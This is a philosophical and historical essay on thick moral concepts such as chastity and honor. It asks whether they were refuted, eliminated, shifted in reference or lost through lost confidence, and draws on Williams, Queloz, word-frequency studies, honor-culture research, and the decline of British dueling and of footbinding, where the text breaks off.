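# Chastity, Honor and Other Abandoned Moral Concepts: Were They Refuted, Eliminated or Changed?

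## What a thick concept is and what it means to lose one

Some moral concepts that once guided how people lived no longer do so in many modern societies. In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman might risk death in a duel because he thought his honor required it, and a woman's reputation for chastity might decide whether she could marry respectably. Most adult speakers of English still understand both words, but few now live by them in the old way. Historians can describe the change in manners and law, but it is harder to judge what became of the concepts themselves. People may have discovered a mistake in them, stopped using them, kept the words but changed their meaning, or stopped trusting them.

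Moral philosophers call honor and chastity thick concepts, meaning concepts that both describe and evaluate. Calling an act cruel condemns it and also gives a fair idea of what happened, since an act that caused no suffering could hardly count as cruel. *Brave*, *selfish*, *tactful* and *chaste* work the same way. A thin concept, such as *good*, *wrong* or *ought*, evaluates with little description. Someone who hears only that Jones did something wrong cannot tell whether Jones stole a car or forgot a birthday.

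The term "thick concept" comes from the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. He seems to have adapted the term from "thick description", Gilbert Ryle's phrase for an account of behavior that includes intentions and purposes as well as bodily movements. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had already borrowed Ryle's phrase for accounts of what behavior means within a particular culture. In 1952 R. M. Hare had distinguished "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words, and his examples roughly match what are now called thin and thick concepts. Williams credited another part of the idea to a seminar given by Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, where he first heard the suggestion that nobody could pick up an evaluative concept without sharing the interest behind it. Matthieu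 Queloz's *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) dates the seminar to the early summer of 1954.

Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "world-guided". A concept is action-guiding if the fact that it applies often gives someone a reason to do something, though other reasons may outweigh it. It is world-guided if the facts determine whether it applies, so that people who have learned it can misapply it, correct one another, and largely agree about new cases. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (Moore, 2003) uses the example of infidelity. Someone who speaks of infidelity is evaluating the situation and usually offering reasons for doing certain things, but has to withdraw the charge if the accused turns out to have broken no agreement.

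Philosophers disagree about how sharp the line is between thick and thin concepts. T. M. Scanlon notes that one might suppose world-guidedness is only a matter of thick concepts having more empirical content. Moral realists, who believe that there are objective values, will presumably add that thin concepts are world-guided too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* raises this as a difficulty for Williams's way of drawing the contrast. Honor and chastity are so clearly thick that the dispute matters little for them.

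A related dispute matters more because it affects what losing a thick concept could mean. On Hare's account, a thick term combines a description of some conduct with a prescription that one ought, or ought not, to do it. If that were right, a society could lose the concept of chastity simply by dropping the commendation and keeping a neutral word for exactly the same women.

Williams, following John McDowell, thought there was no reason to expect a neutral word that applies to exactly the same things as a thick concept. How people extend a concept to new cases depends on the interest it serves, so someone who doesn't understand that interest can't predict how they will extend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of an outsider who doesn't understand the sexual mores behind "chaste" and so can't predict what insiders will apply it to. Counting sexual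 acts would not settle whether a widow who remarries is chaste, or whether a woman who flirts but goes no further is. This argument counts against the view that description alone determines where the concept applies, but a philosopher can still split the concept into descriptive and evaluative parts if the evaluative part helps determine where it applies.

Thick concepts are also easier to lose than thin ones. Queloz confines his book to concepts that are culturally local as well as world-guided and action-guiding, so they compete with alternatives for a role in people's lives. His examples include *blasphemy*, *lese-majesty* and newer concepts such as *gaslighting*. *Chaste* has a role only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and *noble* has a point within a certain kind of honor culture, but it is hard to imagine a society that gave up *good*. Williams held that thick concepts have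 less currency in modern societies than in more traditional ones, and that a society which conducts its ethical life mainly in general terms is a different sort of society. He did not mean this as nostalgia, since he thought stories about a lost age of whole and harmonious communities were myths.

### Words, concepts and conceptions

Losing a concept is easily confused with losing a word. "Chaste" is an English word. The concept is what the word expresses, and a word in another language may express it equally well. Over the centuries, a word can come to express a different concept, and a concept can remain in use after people stop using their old word for it.

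A conception is one person's grasp of a concept. On Queloz's account, my neighbor's conception of chastity covers all the inferences she is disposed to make with the concept, including mistaken ones, while the concept covers the inferences she would make if she grasped it completely. Two Victorians who disagreed over whether a divorced woman could be chaste may therefore have shared the concept but had different conceptions of it. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are (candidates include abilities, mental representations and abstract objects). Queloz leaves the question open because he needs to assume only that the concepts people possess vary with how they classify things and what they infer.

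The reference of a word is what it picks out in the world, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. If "chaste" picks out a certain trait, its extension contains everyone who has that trait. When one of those people dies, the extension shrinks but the reference stays the same. If speakers start using the word for a different trait, its reference changes.

### Using a concept without living by it

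The distinction between engaged and disengaged use, which Queloz takes from Adrian Moore, best explains how people can lose a concept. Engaged use means using a concept as one's own, so that applying it gives one reasons and feelings. Disengaged use means applying it correctly, as an ethnographer would, without taking its reasons as one's own. Moore's example is Shabbat. A non-observant scholar of Judaism can work out what Shabbat rules out and why it matters to those who keep it. An observant Jew does this too, and also stops work on Friday evening.

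Disengaged use still requires an understanding of a concept's evaluative point. Williams's "insightful observer" can follow and anticipate how a community uses its concept, and can even join in discussions of it, but only by grasping that point in imagination. He cannot treat the concept as an odd device for sorting neutral facts. Many people now understand chastity this way. They reject its built-in evaluation, which is why philosophers list it among the "objectionable" thick concepts, but they can still tell which heroines of an old novel count as chaste.

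Queloz adds a level below disengaged use, where a person does not use the concept at all. These levels describe individuals and need not match the state of their community. A historian can be a disengaged user of a concept that nobody alive lives by, and someone can lack a concept that all her neighbors rely on.

People stay at the engaged level through confidence, a trust in the concept that lets them use it without wondering whether they should. This differs from confidence in a particular judgment. A visitor to an aquarium may be unsure whether the animal in front of her is a cannonball jellyfish without doubting the concept at all. Confidence comes in degrees and has two strands, reasons and feelings, and a person can lose one while keeping the other. Queloz imagines someone who no longer treats chastity as a reason for doing anything but has not fully disengaged, because she still feels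 pangs of guilt in connection with it.

Concept loss is mainly a shift from engaged to disengaged use. In the talk *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2024), Queloz warned against modeling it on words falling out of use or languages going extinct, because the number of users need not drop to zero. It need not drop at all, since every speaker in a country might still understand "chaste" and apply it correctly to characters in fiction, but give it no weight in deciding how to live or whom to admire.

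A thick concept both describes and guides action, so when it no longer guides anyone's action, it has lost one of its two functions, even if everybody still understands it. Its descriptive use then depends on people who can still imagine being guided by it. The word "loss" does suggest that the concept has disappeared, which is not true of a concept in disengaged use, and one might say that such a concept has only been demoted.

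Oscar Wilde supplies an illustration. When a hostile questioner at his trial pressed him on whether a certain story was blasphemous, Wilde would not use the word. Queloz points out that he had another course open to him. He could have agreed that the story was blasphemous, for anyone who insisted on looking at it in those terms, and denied that anyone should think about art in those terms at all. The agreement would have been sincere and the story would have met the conditions for the word, but Wilde would have drawn no conclusion about censoring it. (Williams's much-disputed claim that reflection can destroy knowledge grows out of cases with this structure.)

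In his "Replies" of 1995, Williams wrote that for a thick concept to survive reflection, people would have to meet no considerations that led them to "give it up, lose hold on it, or simply drift away from it". He added that modern societies had done one or more of these things with chastity within the past two centuries or less.

The three phrases describe different processes. Giving up a concept is an act, and people who do it can usually state their reasons. Losing hold of one is more like something that happens to them. They may want to keep the concept but find that its reasons no longer move them, much as Queloz describes users who cannot make sense of a concept's norms as binding on themselves, whatever they would choose. Drifting away needs neither a decision nor a struggle, and a society might notice it only a generation later. Williams's phrase "one or more" leaves open which of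 these happened to chastity, and the answer may differ between countries or between classes within one country.

### Four verdicts on a loss

How people gave up a concept is a separate question from what giving it up shows about the concept. Four answers to the second question are possible, and two example sentences help distinguish them. "He was bound in honor to fight" explicitly states an obligation. "She is chaste" looks like a plain report of character, and its bearing on action becomes apparent only in how people then treat her.

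An engaged or a disengaged speaker can use either sentence without changing the wording. A gentleman who said the sentence about honor in 1800 meant that the man had to fight, not that the man had to fight according to people like the speaker. Queloz warns against adding "for us" to the content of such judgments, because this replaces the original thought with a different one. A historian who repeats the gentleman's sentence today can keep its content and withhold her allegiance.

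A concept is refuted when people abandon it because something it presupposes was shown to be false. Magical influence may be an example. Williams argued that claims about it are partly claims about causes, which an outsider can reject as mistaken.

A concept is eliminated when people stop using it and the old word doesn't take on a new meaning. Calling a concept eliminated doesn't explain why people stopped using it or settle whether what they used to say with it was true.

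A reference shift is a change in what a surviving word refers to. Speakers may not notice it, because the sentences they inherit still sound familiar.

People lose confidence in a concept when they no longer trust it enough to use it in the engaged way, although nobody has shown that it rests on a falsehood. They can still apply it correctly, but they no longer accept the reasons it provides.

| Verdict | "He was bound in honor to fight" | "She is chaste" |
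|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Never true of any man, because no such bond existed | Never true of any woman, and "She is unchaste" fares no better |
| Elimination | Nobody now asserts or denies it; people report only that he felt he had to fight | Nobody now asserts or denies it; people who need the facts of her life state them in other words |
| Reference shift | True in the old sense, false if honor now asks only for honesty | True of a faithful wife in one sense, false if the word now picks out only people who abstain from sex |
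| Loss of confidence | May well be true, but gives the speaker no reason to fight or to admire the man | May well be true, but the speaker thinks no better of her for it |

The contrast between refutation and loss of confidence is the easiest to miss, because both can leave a way of thinking that nobody can seriously take up again. Williams compared phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of combustion, with the life of a medieval samurai, neither of which a modern person can adopt. Phlogiston theory is false, since it conflicts with much that people know to be true. It would be wrong to call the samurai's life false, because the obstacle is that there is no longer any way to live it.

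The verdicts can also overlap. Refutation and loss of confidence concern why people gave up a concept, whereas elimination and reference shift concern what happened to the concept and its word afterwards. People might lose confidence in a concept and then stop using it entirely, or they might lose confidence in it but use its word for something else. "Honor" is probably an example of the second, since universities that would expel students for dueling still ask students to sign an honor code.

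## How to show that a concept was lost and not only a word

Each of the four verdicts assumes that a concept was lost. The fact that people rarely call a woman chaste any more shows only that the word is used less. To show that the concept lost its hold, one needs evidence that people stopped treating chastity as a reason to do anything and stopped feeling pride or shame about it. Historians can seldom question the people concerned, so they often begin with printed words, which are plentiful and easy to count. The contexts in which writers use a word are more informative. Conduct and feeling are more informative still, but much harder to observe.

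### What the counts show

Most word counts use Google Books, whose Ngram Viewer shows how often a word appears each year in millions of digitized books. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, used the American books to track moral words through the twentieth century. General terms such as *virtue*, *decency* and *conscience* became rarer, and so did 74 percent of fifty words for particular virtues. The fifty include *honor*, *purity*, *modesty* and *fidelity*, but not *chastity*. According to a Portland Press Herald column on the study, humility words such as *modesty* and *humbleness* fell by 52 percent, and courage words such as *bravery* and *fortitude* by 66 percent.

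In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked how often 304 moral words and word stems appeared in English-language books from any country between 1900 and 2007. They sorted the words into six sets, expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak, and averaged these percentages within each set. Chastity therefore has no separate curve. The closest set is purity, which covers sanctity, self-control and innocence. The frequency of purity words fell steeply from 1900 to about 1980 and then rebounded.

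The use of words for purity's virtues and words for its vices moved almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. This is some evidence that the concept's standing changed. If writers had merely come to think that people were less pure, we would expect talk of impurity to hold steady or grow. A fall in both fits better with writers having less use for the distinction between purity and impurity. The rebound is harder to reconcile with this reading. Wheeler and colleagues tentatively connect the return of moral language after 1980 with the revival of social conservatism, but this doesn't show that purity recovered its old authority, because people also write more about a value when others are contesting it.

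Later work has made the overall decline look doubtful. Prinzing, a researcher on character education, tracked the Kesebirs' fifty words in American books from 1800 to 2022. Their average frequency fell sharply in the nineteenth century, stayed roughly level from about 1920 to the 1990s, and has risen since. It did not change significantly between 1900 and 1999. The Kesebirs had measured how closely each word's frequency correlated with the year, so a rare word in steady decline counted as much as a common one. Prinzing estimated one average change from the raw frequencies of all fifty words, so *love* and *faith* probably counted for more than *humbleness*.

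In *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books*, Hart, Chiu and Epstein (2024) avoided that imbalance by standardizing the frequency of each word or phrase before averaging. They also corrected for the growth of the vocabulary in print, which can make any single word look rarer. Using a much larger dictionary of moral terms, they found that moral language generally became more common over the twentieth century.

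Whether moral words appear to have declined therefore depends on the word list, the arithmetic and the dates. In Language Log's *Ngram morality*, the linguist Mark Liberman noticed that writers with different explanations of the decline had chosen different periods. An economist who disliked big government looked back some 250 years, the Kesebirs took the twentieth century, and a psychologist worried about narcissism started in 1960. Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) also found, in *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, that emotionally loaded words of all kinds declined in Google Books after 1850 and recovered from the 1980s. The purity words began to recover at about the same time, so part of their fall and recovery may have nothing to do with purity.

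Word counts are more convincing when they cover one kind of book and one family of words. Heuser and Le-Khac (2012), in *A Quantitative Literary History of 2,958 Nineteenth-Century British Novels*, started with a few words such as *modesty* and *integrity* and used a computer to find others whose frequency rose and fell with theirs in the novels. They grouped the results by meaning with a historical thesaurus. One group of 136 words concerns social restraint, and its thesaurus headings include modesty and decency, which the thesaurus files under chastity. This group's share of the words in the novels fell by about 55 percent, from about one in every 325 at the start of the century to one in every 700 at the end.

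Even this finding is about how novelists wrote. Heuser and Le-Khac connect it with a move from telling readers about characters to showing them, and their ranking of individual novels supports this. The plot of Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* (1891) depends on a husband's horror at learning that his wife is not a virgin, but the novel ranks in the bottom quarter for words of abstract value, which make up 0.47 percent of its text. Grant Allen's *The Woman Who Did* (1895), whose heroine refuses on principle to marry her lover, ranks in the top quarter at 0.98 percent, almost level with *Pride and Prejudice*. Hardy could build a plot on chastity with little of this vocabulary, and Allen had good reason to use it because he opposed the old sexual morality.

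### What the counts miss

Choosing which words to count already involves a historical judgment. Underwood (2012), in *how not to do things with words*, objected that the Kesebirs had used present-day associations to decide which words belonged to morality. People listing words for leadership today might offer "visionary" but would not think of "loud-voiced", which was high praise for Achilles because a commander had to be heard over the noise of battle. A modern list of words for honor would probably include *integrity* and omit *satisfaction*, which a gentleman demanded when he challenged another to a duel.

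Underwood's other objection is that the mix of books can change. If publishers brought out fewer conduct manuals and fewer admiring biographies of saintly people, *fidelity* would become rarer in print even if every other kind of book used it as often as before.

A word count also gives every occurrence equal weight. A historian may use "honor" many times in a book on dueling without recommending that anyone live by it, and a comic novelist may call a character chaste as a joke. Some uses are fixed expressions that no longer carry the moral concept. A lawyer who says "Your Honor" is not judging the judge's character, and honoring a check means paying it. Such uses can keep a word common after people have stopped living by the concept.

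A concept can survive after the word for it becomes rare. In The New Republic, the linguist John McWhorter answered the Kesebirs by listing expressions that had replaced the declining words. *Humbleness* declined, but people began to call one another "down to earth". *Conscience* declined while "eats at you" became popular. He also thought that concern for decency survives in a vulgar noun for people who knowingly break its rules. One can extend his point to honor and chastity. A teenager who hits someone for disrespecting him in front of his friends behaves much as a duelist did, though he may never speak of honor. Schoolchildren who call a girl a slut are accusing her of lacking chastity, even if they have no word for it.

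Some of McWhorter's examples work better than others, because a replacement may carry only part of the old concept. "Down to earth" describes an easy manner, which an arrogant person can have. "Respect" now expresses the old concept of honor only if people draw the same inferences from it, for instance that a man who lets an insult pass deserves contempt, and word counts cannot show whether they do.

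The words that appear around a term help a little in showing whether its concept was lost. A program can assign each word a position in an abstract space, so that words with similar neighbors in a given decade's texts lie close together. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) used such positions to trace how words acquired moral meanings between the 1800s and the 1990s. The researchers averaged the positions of 1,930 modern moral words to get a moral center, and did the same with neutral words to get a neutral center. If *m* is a word's distance from the moral center and *n* its distance from the neutral one, its moral relevance is e^(−*m*) / (e^(−*m*) + e^(−*n*)). A word equally far from both scores one half. *Discrimination* scores higher over time, because writers in the 1800s used it to mean telling things apart and later writers used it to mean unjust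 treatment. Ramezani and colleagues criticize earlier frequency studies, including the one by Wheeler and colleagues, for assuming that the meanings of moral words stay constant.

The same technique can trace moral attitudes towards a thing. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) describes earlier work on whether words for concepts such as slavery have moral associations, whether those associations are good or bad, and which moral concerns they involve. The first two questions would be useful for chastity. If "chaste" lost its moral associations, people had probably stopped judging anyone by it, whereas if its associations turned from good to bad, they were still judging but had come to reject the ideal.

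But I don't expect this to settle much about honor. Ramezani and colleagues fixed their moral center using word positions from the 1990s, so a word scores high if it lies close to what people moralize about now. A Georgian gentleman's honor had as much to do with rank and courage as with goodness, so it might score low even in a decade when men were dying for it. Context also doesn't distinguish engaged from disengaged use. A careful author of Regency romances surrounds "honor" with the same words as a writer in 1810 did, but may find the whole code ridiculous.

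### Reasons and feelings

Direct evidence of engaged use is about people rather than texts. It has to cover both the weight a person gives a concept's reasons and the feelings the concept engages, since confidence in a concept involves both. Queloz uses rudeness as an example of an attachment that is strong in reasons but weak in feeling. Someone who recognizes and avoids rude behavior but is never irritated by it lives by the concept less fully than someone who is.

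His guilty ex-believer in chastity shows the opposite pattern. Suppose her parents taught her that sex outside marriage would ruin her, and at thirty she thinks this was nonsense. She lives with a man she does not intend to marry, and she did not consider chastity when she decided to. But she still feels guilty on some mornings, and she knows what about. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this "residual internalization".

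Her guilt may be poor evidence that she is still attached to chastity, since she might feel bad about something else. If she has lied to her mother about where she lives, for example, the guilt may come from her concern for honesty or loyalty. We can check by asking what sets the guilt off and what relieves it. If it stops when she tells her mother the truth, chastity had little to do with it. If it continues after her mother has given her blessing, chastity is the better explanation. Another objection is that a feeling she disowns should not count as attachment, any more than a fear of flying counts as a belief that planes are unsafe. This seems partly right. She seems to have lost confidence in the concept as far as her judgment goes, though her feelings have not yet changed to match.

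Conduct alone can mislead in the other direction, because people can do what a concept requires without acting on its reasons. A man may abstain from sex because he fears disease, and an army officer who thought dueling absurd might still have fought to keep his commission. For the same reason, surveys of how many people have or approve of premarital sex are only indirect evidence about chastity. Asking what people count as reasons for and against an action is more useful.

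Queloz applies the idea of confidence to societies as well as individuals, and notes that a society's confidence and its members' confidence affect each other. Upbringing shapes how much a person trusts a concept before she reflects on it, and a concept stays in use only if people keep teaching it. If the woman in the example has a daughter and never teaches her to connect sex with ruin, the daughter may grow up with neither the reason nor the guilt. She will not have given up the concept, because she never had confidence in it. A society can lose the concept of chastity this way even if hardly any adults change their minds.

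### Lost by whom

Honor has not disappeared from the world. According to Cross and Uskul (2022), psychologists believe a culture of honor shapes how people think and feel in Mediterranean and North African countries, Latin America, parts of South Asia, and the southern and mountain states of the United States.

The best-known evidence for the American South comes from three experiments that Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues published in 1996. They studied white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into some of the students in a hallway and called them a vulgar name. Northerners tended to be amused. Southerners tended to be angry, and their levels of testosterone and of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than the northerners' did. In one experiment, the students then met a large man walking toward them in a corridor too narrow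 for both. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The insult barely changed how northerners behaved.

These results measure feeling and conduct without relying on anyone's use of the word "honor", which is an advantage over counting. But they come from a few hundred students at one northern university, and anger at an insult does not have to come from honor. The southerners who were not insulted were the most courteous people in the corridor, so perhaps the southerners came from places where strangers seldom swear at one another, and the insult shocked them more. Cohen and Nisbett would reply that such courtesy is part of an honor culture, because people mind their manners where an insult is dangerous. They may be right, but the experiments alone cannot show it.

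Psychologists who study honor in different countries may not be studying a single concept. Cross, Uskul and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural prototypes and dimensions of honor*, noted that definitions of honor differ with cultural context and asked people in different cultures what they understood by it. When researchers asked Turkish and northern American participants to describe situations that would threaten someone's honor, the Turkish answers more often involved false accusations and physical or sexual attacks. The American answers more often involved criticism of a person's ideas or evidence that the person lacked integrity. The American participants may have kept the word but lost much of what honor once required.

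Smith et al. (2020) asked university students in 29 samples from 24 nations how far the people around them live by a logic of honor rather than dignity or face. The Psychological Science Accelerator plans to map all three across the world in a collaborative project, *PSA-JTF2*. Such maps will show where honor matters socially, but a student who reports that her neighbors care about honor may not care about it herself, which would make her a disengaged user of the concept.

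Honor killings are evidence that engaged use of the concept survives. Relatives murder someone, usually a woman, because they believe her conduct, often sexual, has disgraced the family. In 2016 the Pakistani social-media star Qandeel Baloch was killed by her brother, who told reporters that she had dishonored the family. Pakistan's parliament changed the law later that year to make it harder for such killers to go free when relatives forgive them. A court convicted the brother in 2019, and another acquitted him in 2022 after the family had pardoned him. So Pakistanis disagree deeply about what honor can justify, and it would be wrong to say either that Pakistan lives by this concept or that it has abandoned it.

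The concept of family honor also crosses borders. In London in 2006, the father and uncle of Banaz Mahmod, a twenty-year-old woman from an Iraqi Kurdish family, arranged her murder because she had left her husband and fallen in love with another man. Most Londoners would not have understood their reasons as reasons for anything, and many Kurds would have condemned them. The claim that Britain had lost the concept of family honor would therefore have been true of most people in the country, but not of the men who killed her.

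Class differences can also mislead historians about a loss within one nation. Most of the books in Google's collection came from university libraries, and they record what people published, which may differ from what most people thought. The gentleman's honor never bound farm laborers, so its decline affected only a small part of the population, whose letters and memoirs survive in quantity. Historians who generalize from those papers to "the English" make the loss look larger than it was. Nor does the survival of a concept in one group prove that no loss occurred. Millions still accept the Catholic Church's teaching that chastity is a virtue, but that doesn't show that chastity still governs marriage prospects in Paris. People in every decade also tend to believe that morals are declining, so their testimony about a loss is unreliable.

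Sex also matters for chastity in a way that class and country do not, because men used the concept to judge women far more often than to judge themselves. The people who applied it were therefore often not the people judged by it. A man who has never felt guilty about his own affairs, but would not marry a woman who had had as many, still treats chastity as a reason for action. He may refuse to marry her even if she stopped believing in it years ago.

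## What honor demanded, and what ended the duel and footbinding

A gentleman's honor, like a woman's chastity, depended on the people who judged it. Those people are central to the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's account of honor in *The Honor Code* (2010), which examines how dueling in Britain, footbinding in China and the Atlantic slave trade ended. He told Big Think that honor is "an entitlement to respect that's governed by some code or other". Someone with a sense of honor cares about deserving this respect as well as receiving it. A soldier who ran from a battle unseen may still be respected, but if he has a sense of honor he will be ashamed, because he has lost his right to that respect.

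Appiah calls the people who acknowledge the same code an honor world. They know what the code requires of each of them, and they give or withdraw respect accordingly. A duke lost no honor if his coachman thought him a coward, because the coachman did not belong to his honor world. Appiah's explanations depend heavily on who enters an honor world and whose opinions its members come to care about.

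Members of an honor world owe one another respect as equals, which Appiah calls peer honor. They also esteem some members more than others for their achievements, which he calls competitive honor. The Duke of Wellington, who defeated Napoleon at Waterloo, had far more competitive honor than the Earl of Winchilsea, who had done little of note, but as gentlemen the two were equals. Competitive honor comes in degrees, but a gentleman either had peer honor or had lost it. Dueling protected peer honor, which Wellington's victory at Waterloo could not secure when Winchilsea insulted him.

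The code's demands varied with rank and sex. A gentleman had to answer an insult from another gentleman, but he could ignore one from a shopkeeper. A lady could not send a challenge. Her honor depended mainly on her chastity, and if a man insulted it, her husband or brother was expected to fight him. A gentleman could keep a mistress without losing his honor, though his mistress lost hers.

Appiah also told Princeton Alumni Weekly that honor may or may not align with morality. A code of honor can therefore require an act that everyone in the honor world believes is wrong. Many duelists seem to have believed that dueling was wrong but that honor required it, which explains why telling them it was a sin had so little effect.

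### The rules of a duel

A duel began with an insult. The American Society of Arms Collectors' *A Brief History of English Pistol Dueling* (2000) gives as examples insulting a lady, manhandling a weaker man, seducing a schoolgirl and calling a man a liar. Gentlemen could have taken some of these quarrels to court but were too proud to let common law decide what their dignity was worth. Calling a man a liar was especially serious because gentlemen relied on one another's word.

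The offended man usually asked for an explanation or an apology, and if he got neither he sent a challenge. The other man could decline if the challenger was not a gentleman, but otherwise a refusal looked like cowardice. Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, quotes a challenge from John Knill, who proposed weapons "which may be carried in the pocket" because he supposed that neither man knew enough about swords. Pistols made the fight more equal, since anyone could quickly learn to fire one.

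Each principal chose a friend as his second. By the late eighteenth century, the seconds were mainly negotiators who tried to reconcile the principals and, if that failed, agreed on the place, the distance and the signal to fire. In the seventeenth century, seconds had often fought too. When the Duke of Buckingham met the Earl of Shrewsbury in 1668, three men fought on each side. All six were wounded, and two died.

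The exchange of fire gave the offended man satisfaction, even if he hit no one. Each man had shown that he would rather risk death than lose his standing, and both could then leave as gentlemen. Under an Irish code of 1777, a man who had called another a liar could explicitly beg pardon, exchange two shots and then apologize, or exchange three shots and then explain himself. If he apologized after the shots, nobody could attribute the apology to fear.

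Shoemaker argues that during the eighteenth century the purpose of a duel shifted from defeating an opponent to demonstrating courage, and the death rates fit this. In his sample of London duels from 1660 to 1800, more than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died and about another quarter were wounded. Pistols replaced swords after the middle of the eighteenth century, and a duelist's chance of dying fell by about two-thirds, to around 7 percent. Pistols were becoming more accurate, so the drop must have come from how men used them. Ian Morton, in Country Life, puts the recorded pistol duels between 1785 and 1845 at about 1,000 and says that about one in five was fatal, which would mean that roughly one duelist in ten died. Both rates are probably too high, because a harmless duel was less likely to leave a record.

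Duels were never common. Corfield's *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* cites Shoemaker's count of 236 in the London area between 1660 and 1830, fewer than 1.5 a year. The average reached 4.5 a year between 1776 and 1800, though part of that peak may come from the greater number of newspapers reporting duels. These counts leave out men who obeyed the code without fighting, such as a man who chose his words carefully for forty years to avoid a challenge.

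### Why British gentlemen stopped dueling

In March 1829 Wellington was prime minister, and his government was passing a law to let Catholics sit in Parliament. Winchilsea accused him in a newspaper of using a show of Protestant zeal to hide his real designs, and refused to withdraw the charge. Wellington challenged him to a duel. They met on Battersea Fields, where Wellington fired and missed, perhaps on purpose, and Winchilsea fired into the air. Winchilsea's second then produced a written statement of regret, which Wellington accepted only after the second added the word "apology".

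Wellington's duel with Winchilsea was against the law, Christian teaching and his own inclinations. According to a review of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, if Wellington had killed Winchilsea, the House of Lords would have tried him and he would at least have had to resign. He fought because he thought his honor as a gentleman required it. Some of the public laughed at him, and some critics said he should have treated Winchilsea's insult with contempt.

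A fatal duel between two British army officers caused outrage in 1843. Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett and Lieutenant Alexander Munro, who had married sisters, quarreled over how Munro had handled Fawcett's affairs while Fawcett was serving abroad. Munro shot Fawcett near Camden Town in London, and Fawcett died two days later. The government refused his widow a pension. Prince Albert suggested that officers take such quarrels to courts of honor, but the military authorities did not adopt his plan. In 1844 they amended the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, so that an officer could lose his commission for sending or accepting a challenge, or for failing to do his best to prevent a duel.

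Few duels followed, though Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion* mentions one that Sir William Gregory fought in 1851 over the concealed ownership of a horse. His second wondered whether death was the right penalty for lying about a horse. The last fatal duel in England, in 1852, was between two Frenchmen.

Appiah points out that the arguments against dueling were much older than its end. The church had called it a sin, the law treated killing in a duel as murder, and Enlightenment philosophers had called it irrational. *What Drives Social Progress?* (Garner 2010) quotes his remark that dueling "was always murderous and irrational". So Appiah argues that something else must have changed, and he thinks it was the honor world. Merchants, lawyers and doctors who had made money fought duels to show that they were gentlemen. Cheap newspapers let ordinary people read about the duels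 of prominent men and laugh at them. Aristocrats gave up a custom that no longer set them apart. "It was the increasing vulgarity of the duel that finally made its wickedness perspicuous", Appiah writes. *The Honour Code* (Goldblatt 2010) notes that Appiah takes the idea from Oscar Wilde, who said that war would lose its fascination only when people thought it vulgar.

Historians disagree about what ended the duel. Donna Andrew gives more credit to its opponents, who spent the eighteenth century developing a rival idea of society based on Christianity, commerce and one law for everybody. She thinks dueling ended when that idea prevailed. Antony Simpson is closer to Appiah, stressing the middle-class men who took up the duel for the status it conferred. Masterson, in *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman*, traces this explanation to a nineteenth-century claim that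 aristocrats had abandoned the duel to "ridicule and shopboys". She notes that Stephen Banks, who wrote about English duelists in *Killing with Courtesy* (2008), rejects it.

The vulgarity explanation also does not fit the rest of Europe well. Dueling continued in France, Germany and Italy into the twentieth century, and in Germany middle-class students and reserve officers took it up enthusiastically. If a custom loses its appeal when people of lower rank copy it, German aristocrats should have dropped dueling too. Appiah could reply that British gentlemen faced a freer press and a Parliament that was ending their other privileges, but then political change explains much of the difference. Goldblatt concludes roughly the same thing when he says that shifts in class and international power drive Appiah's revolutions.

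Shoemaker thinks that Londoners became less tolerant of violence during the eighteenth century, that elite men came to see honor as something internal, and that newspapers and courts gave them other ways to defend a reputation. If he is right, much of the change in honor took place before Wellington was born or while he was young, and the ridicule of his 1829 duel came near the end of a long process. Masterson questions one piece of evidence often used for this view, the move of duels from the streets to commons and heaths, because duelists may have moved there for the open ground that pistols, unlike swords, need.

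The amended Articles of War probably mattered more than earlier laws. An officer who followed earlier statutes and sermons by refusing a challenge risked his standing among his fellow officers, who might force him out of the regiment. After 1844, he risked his commission if he accepted one. This would have made officers more reluctant to fight even if none of them had changed their minds about honor.

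These causes overlap so closely in time that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Appiah's claim that moral argument was not enough seems right, because people had argued against dueling for centuries while gentlemen went on doing it. The arguments may still have had an effect. The New York Review of Books reviewer suggests that old moral and legal objections gained force once class relations and public opinion had changed, and this is hard to rule out. By 1840, for example, an evangelical who condemned dueling could help to embarrass a duke in a way he could not have in 1750.

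### Footbinding

Footbinding lasted much longer than the English duel and harmed far more people. It appeared in China during the Song dynasty (960–1279), at first among dancers and women of the imperial court, and spread down the social ranks over several centuries. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates 2017) draws on interviews with 1,800 elderly women, many of whom had bound feet. Bossen and Gates roughly estimate, with admitted guesswork, that nearly 200 million Chinese women had bound feet in the nineteenth century alone.

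Mothers usually began binding their daughters' feet when the girls were between about five and eight. According to Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel, and kept the foot in tight bandages day and night to produce a bowed, pointed foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful. Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died, which interviews with survivors cannot confirm. Some regions practiced a milder version that only folded the toes under.

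One of the women in the interviews, whom Bossen and Gates call Lovely Flower, was seven when her mother took her out to the buckwheat fields, bound her feet and made her walk home. Her mother told her that her feet were too big and that no family would want her as a daughter-in-law. At home, her mother made her sit down and spin thread.

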